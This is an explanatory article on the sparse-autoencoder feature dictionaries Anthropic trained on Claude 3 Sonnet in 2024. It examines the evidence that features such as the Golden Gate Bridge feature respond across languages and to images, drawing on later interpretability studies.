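# Multilingual and image-responsive features in Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

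## What was the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and what is a feature?

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model that Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of unlabelled numbers on the way to its answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024, describes an attempt to interpret these numbers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, to break the model's internal activity into millions of parts called features. Each feature has a direction in that activity and a strength, its activation, at every token. Many seem to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a city or a type of error in computer code. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When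 the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The full set of features that one sparse autoencoder has learned is called a dictionary, and the researchers trained three dictionaries on Sonnet.

The study first appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's researchers publish such work. The team posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 28 May 2026 with its 2024 date unchanged, so references dated 2026 describe the same experiments on the same model. In the arXiv abstract, the researchers admit that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. That is a major admission for a study with "monosemanticity" in its title, since the word means that a feature responds to only one concept.

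### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit of a neural network that outputs one number for each token. If every neuron responded to one concept, a researcher could interpret a model one neuron at a time. Some neurons do, such as those in image networks that respond to curves, but they seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

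Neurons like these are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. When the first one gives a high output, there are at least four possible explanations, and a reader can't choose between them without looking at the rest of the network. A single concept also usually involves many neurons at once. In its announcement for general readers, Anthropic compared neurons to letters and features to the words they make up.

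### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for such neurons that most later work on dictionaries builds on. The explanation has two parts. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activity. If two concepts are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activity is the sum $a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. The second part, superposition itself, is that a network can represent more concepts than its activity has dimensions.

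A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more if the directions need only be nearly at right angles. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that if $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap allowed between any two directions of length 1, the number that fit grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$. A space with thousands of dimensions can therefore have room for millions of concepts.

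The drawback is interference. Suppose a network represents five concepts as directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present with strength 1, measuring along the first one's direction gives $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. The extra 0.31 comes from the neighbour. A network can tolerate errors of this size if the two concepts seldom occur together, as is true of most pairs, such as lithium and the Alamo.

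Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They built a tiny network that had to pass five concepts of differing importance through two dimensions and then filter the result with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

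These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple example in which two neurons store two concepts along perpendicular directions, and both directions are then rotated by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

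Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which training itself favours a polysemantic neuron. In their example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both A and B.

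The Sonnet dictionary therefore cannot settle whether the theory of superposition is right. Barez and colleagues note that methods of this type can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo. The theory gave the Anthropic team a reason to look for more features than dimensions, but separate tests are needed to determine what those features mean.

### What the sparse autoencoder does

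Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activity at one token and one layer, a list of $D$ numbers. The sparse autoencoder has to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from a few active units out of a very large set of $F$, where $F$ is much bigger than $D$. Each unit is a feature. It has two learned vectors, and the first, its encoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i$, decides when the feature fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

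Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the output of feature number $i$, the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned number that raises or lowers the bar for firing. Because of the ReLU, any total below zero becomes zero and the feature stays silent. The second vector, the decoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$, is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activity $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when it fires:

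$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_F + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

with $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ a learned constant that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|\,\right]$$

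The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over the training data, $\sum$ means a sum over all $F$ features, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term measures how much the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The second penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and the decoder vector huge, instead of using fewer features. Templeton and colleagues treat the product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|$ as the feature's activation.

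In a small invented example, the activity has two dimensions and the dictionary has four features. All the constants $b$ are zero, and every decoder vector has length 1. The activity to rebuild is $\mathbf{x} = (2.6,\ 0.8)$.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1 |
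| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0 |

Two features fire, and the decoder adds their contributions to get $2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, which matches the input exactly. The encoder vectors for features 1 and 2 have to differ from their decoder vectors because the two decoder vectors overlap. The encoder vectors correct for this overlap so that neither feature's activation includes the other's contribution.

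Other combinations would rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ equally well. For example, feature 1 at about 3.67 and feature 3 at about 1.33 also give (2.6, 0.8). Training favours the solution in the table because its penalty on activations is smaller. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for that solution and $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ for the alternative. But the penalty also makes activations too low, even when a feature is clearly present, which Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. Lowering both activations in the table by 0.1 changes the rebuilt vector to (2.44, 0.72), which adds a squared error of 0.032 but reduces the penalty to 1.4. The total is then 1.432, lower than the 1.5 for exact reconstruction. Several later designs avoid shrinkage, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and dropping the penalty. The Sonnet dictionaries predate most of these designs and used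 the penalty.

The autoencoder receives no labels or list of concepts, and its loss does not measure meaning. A person or another language model describes a feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret and that explain the model's behaviour.

### The one-layer study of 2023

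Anthropic first tried the method at length on a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons, about the smallest language model that has the problem. Bricken and colleagues published the results on 4 October 2023. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity and concentrated on one with 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired. One of the researchers then rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, using examples from across the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The features they examined most closely, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as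 text), were chosen because they were easy to check. As a control, the team scrambled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. This dictionary still had features for single tokens, but the team could make little sense of the others, which suggests that the interpretable features partly reflect what the model had learned and not just the statistics of text. Bricken and colleagues did not think their features were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some mixing of meanings remained among the weak activations.

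A separate group reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Neither study could show that the method would work on a model people used.

### The three Sonnet dictionaries

For Sonnet, the team moved from neurons to the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token and to which every layer adds its output. They used the stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find its more abstract concepts. The stream is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training the dictionary took less compute. It also sums the work of all earlier layers, so a concept that several layers build up between them should appear there as a whole. Unlike the neurons in the 2023 study, the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate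 the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something, which makes a method for finding meaningful directions more necessary than it was for neurons.

The model was the finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in public use, not the raw model from the first stage of training. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders don't know the value of $D$. The three dictionaries differ mainly in how many features they contain.

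| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dead feature here is one that did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead features are probably units that training never put to use, but a working feature for something extremely rare could also count as dead. Fewer than 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary fired in that sample. The team's feature labels follow the table, so 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary.

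In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token. In the largest dictionary, that is less than 0.001% of all features, which is the sense in which the autoencoder is sparse. The active features explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity (a measure of how much the activity differs from token to token). The dictionary does not capture what the model does with the remaining variance, which is up to 35% of the total.

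Anthropic also says that the features cover only a small subset of the concepts the model has learned, and that finding all of those concepts with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model did. A concept without a feature in these dictionaries may still be present in Sonnet.

Anthropic trained the dictionary using text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data. This data included no images and no dialogues in the "Human" and "Assistant" format in which people normally used Sonnet and on which Anthropic had finetuned it. The features that respond to pictures, or that matter in conversations with users, therefore emerged without any images or such dialogues in the dictionary's training data.

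### What it would take to show a single meaning

The word "feature" has two senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model's activity that predicts the presence of a concept and also plays a causal role in how the model expresses it. By that definition, a unit of a sparse autoencoder is a feature only if it meets both conditions. Templeton and colleagues call every unit a feature, including dead ones, so a feature in their sense need not correspond to a concept. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Later evidence gives a reason for caution. According to Barez and colleagues, two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although the frequent and clear ones tend to recur.

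A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and this has to be tested for any given feature. The 2023 study shows how to do so with Arabic script, which a computer can recognise without judging what the text means.

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% in its upper range. A study that shows only the passages with the highest activations will therefore make almost any feature look specific, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when inspected this way.

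Sensitivity, by contrast, is how often a feature fires when its concept is present. The Arabic feature did less well on this measure. It missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in all five places where the prefix appeared in a random set of examples, and a different feature fired there instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes but misses some of them, because other features fire on the ones in words like "don't" and "we'll". Such a feature may well have a single meaning that is narrower than the label "apostrophe" suggests.

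A feature influences behaviour if changing its activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This test is needed because the autoencoder learns only from the model's activity, so it could pick up a pattern that the later parts of the model never use.

Showing that a feature means the Golden Gate Bridge, and only that, requires evidence of its specificity, its sensitivity and its influence on the model's behaviour. A highly specific feature might respond to only part of the concept, such as the bridge's name in English, while a highly sensitive one might also fire on every other bridge. Even a feature that is both specific and sensitive might have no effect on what the model writes, and a strong effect on the writing does not show what makes the feature fire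 in ordinary use. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues set out to establish all three properties for their chosen features. For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues list only specificity and influence on behaviour as claims to establish. They found sensitivity hard to measure because they lacked an unbiased way to produce text about a given concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they offer one basic check of sensitivity, using sentences about the bridge in several languages.

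## Does the Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to the bridge across languages?

The evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature (34M/31164353) responds to the bridge in languages other than English comes from six sentences. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The feature fired strongly on all six and had the highest average activation of any feature on each. The researchers call this a "basic check" and leave further investigation to future work. Later studies of other models give good evidence that languages share features, but less reason to think that a feature's label holds equally well in every language.

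### The six sentences

Wikipedia articles in other languages often give the English name of a place in brackets after the local one. The researchers removed these English names because the feature could otherwise have fired on them alone. Five of the six languages also use non-Latin scripts, and the sixth, Vietnamese, translates the name.

The Greek name of the bridge spells the sound of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names translate its meaning, and the Japanese and Korean sentences include both kinds of name. A feature that responded only to the sound of the English name would therefore have failed to respond in at least three of the languages.

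A feature for Korean text in general, if the dictionary has one, would fire on most tokens of the Korean sentence and so rank high by average activation. The bridge feature ranked above any such feature, and above any feature for encyclopedia openings, suspension bridges or San Francisco.

As a test of sensitivity, it has the advantage that the sentences come from existing articles, which nobody wrote with the feature in mind.

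### How one feature can cover several languages

If the same feature fires on an English and a Greek sentence about the bridge, Sonnet's activity on both must share a component along the feature's encoder vector. The autoencoder was trained without information about which texts were translations of each other, so this shared component must come from Sonnet.

The simplest explanation is that the model's activity is a sum of directions. Sonnet would represent a Greek mention of the bridge by adding a direction for the bridge to one for Greek text, and an English mention by adding the same bridge direction to one for English. This would also need far fewer directions. With 1,000 landmarks and 50 languages, Sonnet would need 1,050 directions if landmarks and languages had separate ones, but 50,000 if each landmark had its own direction in each language.

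Sonnet could still represent the bridge somewhat differently in the two languages, even though they share a feature in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that concepts which are rare in the training text often have no feature of their own, and mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in Greek must be very rare. The dictionary would therefore probably have no Greek-only feature for the bridge, even if the representations differed. The shared feature would still fire, and the difference would end up in other features or in the part of Sonnet's activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

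### Five features on the word "Bridge"

The bridge feature is one of several that respond to the bridge's name. To find features for a given concept, the researchers often typed a short prompt and looked at which features were most active on one of its tokens. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were these, strongest first:

| Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
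| 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages, such as the Russian "мосту" |
| 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" |
| 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
| 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

The dictionary thus has separate features for the landmark, for the word "bridge" and for the use of that word in a name. This makes it more plausible that the landmark feature is specific, because it doesn't also have to represent bridges in general. A Korean sentence about some other bridge could activate the features for the word and for bridge names without activating the landmark feature. An experiment would be needed to find out whether it does, since the descriptions in the table come from looking at text on which each feature fires,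 not from a test like the one on the six sentences.

According to their descriptions, two of the five features respond to several languages, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature is not the only one that does. The Russian and German examples also suggest that the dictionary's training text was not all English.

### Gaps in the test

A feature that responds to the words "golden gate" in any language could also explain the Wikipedia result, since each of the six sentences contains a translation of those words, either in the name of the bridge or in that of the strait beneath it. The landmark feature had a higher average than the feature for phrases with "Golden Gate" on every sentence. This counts against the alternative explanation, but it doesn't show how the landmark feature behaves when the phrase means something else. Russian text about the medieval gate in Kyiv could test this, since that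 gate is also called "Золотые ворота" (Golden Gates).

The test did not include comparison sentences about a similar subject, such as the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Brooklyn Bridge in the same six languages. These would have shown whether the feature distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from another famous American suspension bridge in languages other than English. The team did estimate how often the feature fires on something else, but they used the dictionary's training text and did not make separate estimates for each language.

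Encyclopedia openings are also about the easiest text to test with, because they immediately name the subject and say what and where it is. A passage from a Greek novel that describes a character driving north out of San Francisco over the water, without naming the bridge, would be a harder test of whether the feature responds to the bridge itself or only to its name.

Six sentences are a small sample. Even if the languages had been chosen at random, six successes out of six would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a feature that fires in only 61% of languages, because $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$. They were not chosen at random, and all six have large Wikipedias and plenty of text online. The researchers do not say whether they tried others. A language with little text online would have been more informative, since a model has less opportunity to connect that language's words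 to concepts learned from English.

Finally, the test covered only one landmark. Templeton and colleagues write that many of their features are multilingual, and their abstract describes the features in general that way, but they don't say how many are. The two other multilingual features in the table don't indicate the number either, because they were found in a search for features related to the same bridge.

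### Python, Java and Haskell

In the same study, a group of features for low-level elements of code, such as parts of its syntax, mostly failed to carry over between programming languages. Templeton and colleagues chose these features mainly because they fired on Python examples. Some also fired on Java, but the group did not carry over to Haskell.

Python and Java share much of their notation. For instance, both put a function's arguments in brackets and have loops that start with "for". Haskell writes the arguments after the function's name without brackets and has no such loops. A feature that responds to Python's notation should therefore also respond to Java, but not to Haskell.

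The researchers suggest that more abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, though they found only one example, a code error feature that fires on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme. The suggestion fits the bridge feature, since the bridge is the same object whatever a language calls it. It also means that the share of multilingual features should depend on which kind of feature one counts, so "multilingual" cannot describe the dictionary as a whole.

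### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic returned to the question in March 2025 with a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons instead of rebuilding the residual stream. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

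The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts, in English, French and Chinese. Only 10 of the 27 influenced the answer enough to appear in the researchers' simplified diagrams of all three computations, so the features that mattered most for the answer varied from language to language.

The researchers also changed features to see how the output changed, which they had not done across languages in the Wikipedia test. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. The synonym experiment needed activations six times as strong as the natural ones, so it does not show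 that the features have this much influence at their natural strength. But features found in English had the expected effect in French and Chinese, which is stronger evidence of a shared meaning than the fact that they activate in each language.

To see how general the pattern was, the team took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. For two versions with feature sets $A$ and $B$, the measure of overlap was

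$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activated 300 features and 200 of them were the same, the overlap would be $200/400$, or 50%. As a baseline, the team made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs.

Languages shared the most features in the middle layers, while features at the beginning and end of the model were much more tied to one language. The overlap also grew with model size. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The increase was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, the pairs that don't share a writing system.

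These results support the 2024 reading of the bridge feature, because the Sonnet dictionary came from the middle of the model, where one would now expect the most sharing, and Sonnet was a large model for its time. They are not direct evidence about Sonnet's features, though. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes from September of that year, reports that the overlap within a given model rises with the length of the text.

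This could have been an artefact, because a longer text gives more chances for weak, meaningless activations and some features may respond only to a token's position. To check, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Sentences do not on average get longer through a paragraph, so meaningless activations should have affected both comparisons equally. The last sentences overlapped more. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Anthropic concludes that the model probably develops a fuller understanding as it reads, which makes texts with the same meaning look more alike and texts with different meanings less alike. If Sonnet works the same way, shared features are hard to find in the opening sentence of an article, which makes the result for the bridge slightly more impressive.

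### Grammar in Llama and Aya

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's internals, so independent tests use models whose weights anyone can download. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in two of these models in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Llama-3-8B learned from text that was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream halfway through each model, the same place as in the Sonnet study.

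They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense from the model's activity, with one probe for each property in each language. For every probe, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. They then compared these lists between languages with the same measure of overlap Anthropic used.

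The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which means two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Lists for different properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so the sharing did not come mainly from a few features that matter for every property. The two models gave largely similar results, even though only Aya's developers had set out to cover many languages.

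Brinkmann and colleagues then set features to zero and tested the probes again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages, a lenient threshold. Setting all the multilingual features to zero lowered the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Setting only the most multilingual quarter to zero lowered it to 64%, so most of the effect came from a small group of features shared by many languages.

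In a final experiment, the team fixed a single feature at a high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted grammatical property, for example turning a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and rarely disturbed others. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. Some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

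For the bridge feature, the most useful part of this work is its count of features shared between languages, which the Sonnet study lacks. Other models have features at the same depth that work across languages, and these account for much of how those models handle grammar. But the highest overlap between two languages was 50%, so even in that case about a third of each language's influential features were missing from the other's list. Many languages also mark gender or number in almost every sentence, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge might appear only a handful of times in a model's Greek training text.

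### Features for a single language

Other researchers have looked for features that respond to only one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a way to find them in the residual stream. The method takes a feature's mean activation on text in one language, subtracts the average of its means in the other languages, and ranks features by the difference. Some features had a particularly high mean in one language and a very low mean in the others.

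Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a stricter definition of a language-specific feature on the small model Llama 3.2 1B, with text in 15 languages. A feature had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half its rate in that one. Of about two million features across all layers, 540 passed.

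That is fewer than 0.03%, but the rest are not necessarily multilingual. The 10% rule excludes almost every feature that represents a particular thing. A feature that fired only on the Golden Gate Bridge in Thai, for example, would fail it by a wide margin.

When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for a given language, out of the 540, the model became worse at predicting text in that language and changed relatively little in the others. English was an exception, perhaps because its features are more finely divided. Most of the 540 were in the middle to late layers, while frequent features common to nine or more languages were in the early to middle ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the early layers were highly language-specific. This difference may arise because the Haiku comparison included every feature that fired, while the Llama study included only very frequent ones.

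Andrylie and colleagues describe a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil" and a Hindi one for "Pakistan". These labels look like counterexamples to the bridge feature, because if a model had a separate feature for a country in each language, that would count against the idea of one feature per concept.

The selection rule makes this reading doubtful. A feature that fires in at least 98% of Thai examples cannot be responding only to Thailand, because most of those examples are about something else. It more likely responds to Thai text in general, and most strongly to the country's name. The labels come from the passages with the highest activations, and the researchers say that such labels often don't fit weaker activations. They also report a Japanese feature that is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, which is hard to explain with any simple label.

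A better test takes a feature labeled with some meaning and checks whether it fires when that meaning appears in another language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Fixed rules convert one alphabet into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words. The labels came from automated interpretability, in which a language model writes the feature descriptions.

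When the content was the same but the language, script or wording differed, the sets of active features overlapped by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. This agrees with the Anthropic results. But features whose labels described a meaning failed to activate on it up to four times more often in Serbian than in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Karne concludes that such labels describe how a feature behaves in the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data, rather than the concept itself.

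Of all the later results, this one limits the 2024 reading most directly. Karne's two findings are compatible, because a model can use many of the same features in two languages while any one of them fires less reliably in the second. The bridge feature passed in all six languages that the Anthropic team reports, including Russian, which is also written in Cyrillic, so its label may be one of the better ones. That is no reason to assume the same of the millions of other features in the Sonnet dictionary, most of which have never been checked in a second language.

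### Does the shared part lean towards English?

A feature that fires in several languages might represent a concept independently of any language, or the model might in effect translate everything into English first. The Haiku study found signs of both. Its features for largeness worked in all three languages but had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in the other two languages.

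Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied when a model determines the content and language of its output. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a prompt with a different sentence. If both copies had the same effect, the effect could not depend on the content.

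In all three models tested, the switch to English came first. At that layer, copying from the wrong sentence changed the output to English about as well as copying from the right one. The sentence's content began to matter one layer later. When the successful and failing prompts both asked for English, copying from the right sentence now improved the translation, while copying from the wrong one made it worse. The choice of a particular non-English language came much later.

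| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 (47% of the way) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

The content result supports the idea of shared features, because what the model had extracted from a Hindi sentence helped it translate the Kashmiri version. The English signal complicates this, because it appears near the middle of these models, where the Sonnet dictionary was trained. If Sonnet is similar, the bridge feature may represent a concept biased towards English rather than a language-neutral one. However, the experiment looked at models about to write, while the Wikipedia test recorded what happened as Sonnet read.

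Such a lean toward English does not necessarily mean that English causes features to be shared across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared representations emerged even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data, which suggests that they don't depend on a dominant language and that English mostly affects their details.

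Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with features from sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, copying the full activity put 76–97% of the outputs into English when English was the target language of the successful prompt. Adding features for English, removing features for the original language, or doing both put only 0–5% into English. The 50 best features accounted for only about half of the direction that separated the two languages at these layers, compared with about 80% a few layers earlier. The researchers acknowledge that a different dictionary might do better, and their dictionaries for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the activity too poorly to give a conclusive result. But the Gemma dictionary was fairly accurate and still missed a signal with a large effect on the output. A dictionary can therefore make a model's activity look more independent of language than it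 is, and the Sonnet dictionary may do this too.

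## Why did a dictionary trained only on text respond to pictures?

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text, and such models usually turn a picture into vectors that pass through the same residual stream as words. A feature learned from text can then fire on part of a picture if the vector there points far enough along the feature's encoder vector. Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to both text and pictures, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But they chose the pictures by hand, and a feature can fire on a picture even if the model represents the concept in a rather different direction for pictures. Later tests on other models have found some features that cover both text and images, but in some models text features describe images poorly.

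### From pixels to the residual stream

In the most common design, a separate network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and computes vectors that describe them. A projector, which can be as simple as a single matrix, converts each vector to the length the language model works with. The results are called image tokens, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the user's text. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, write the conversion as

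$$e_v = P_\theta(v)$$

where $v$ is the list of vectors from the vision encoder, $P_\theta$ is the projector and $e_v$ is the list of image tokens.

An image encoder can turn one picture into hundreds or thousands of vectors. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 produces 4,096 vectors for a picture of 896 × 896 pixels, one for each square of 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder in InternVL3-14B, another open model, produces 256 for a picture of 448 × 448 pixels, one for each square of 28 × 28 pixels.

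Each image token has its own vector in the residual stream, just as a word does. A sparse autoencoder only needs a vector of the right length as input, so researchers can run a text-trained dictionary on image tokens without changing it. The output is meaningful only if the image vectors resemble those for text.

The way such models learn gives some reason to expect their activity for images to resemble their activity for text. Kravets and colleagues trained only the projector, leaving the vision encoder and the language model unchanged, until the model described pictures correctly. Because the language model could not learn a new format for images, the projector had to produce vectors that the existing layers could already use. If a patch shows a cat, its vector has to lead those layers to write "cat", and one way to do this is to resemble the activity for text about cats.

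Some models use cross-attention modules, which Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) mention in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* as the main alternative to a projector. These modules let the text tokens draw information from the picture, so the picture needs no positions of its own in the stream. A feature could then respond to the picture only through the text tokens. Anthropic has not published Claude 3's design, so outsiders don't know which method Sonnet uses, or whether its language layers kept changing while it learned to handle images.

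### Hidden cameras and a USB drive in a piece of jewellery

Templeton and colleagues examine four interpretable features in detail: those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. All four fired on relevant images.

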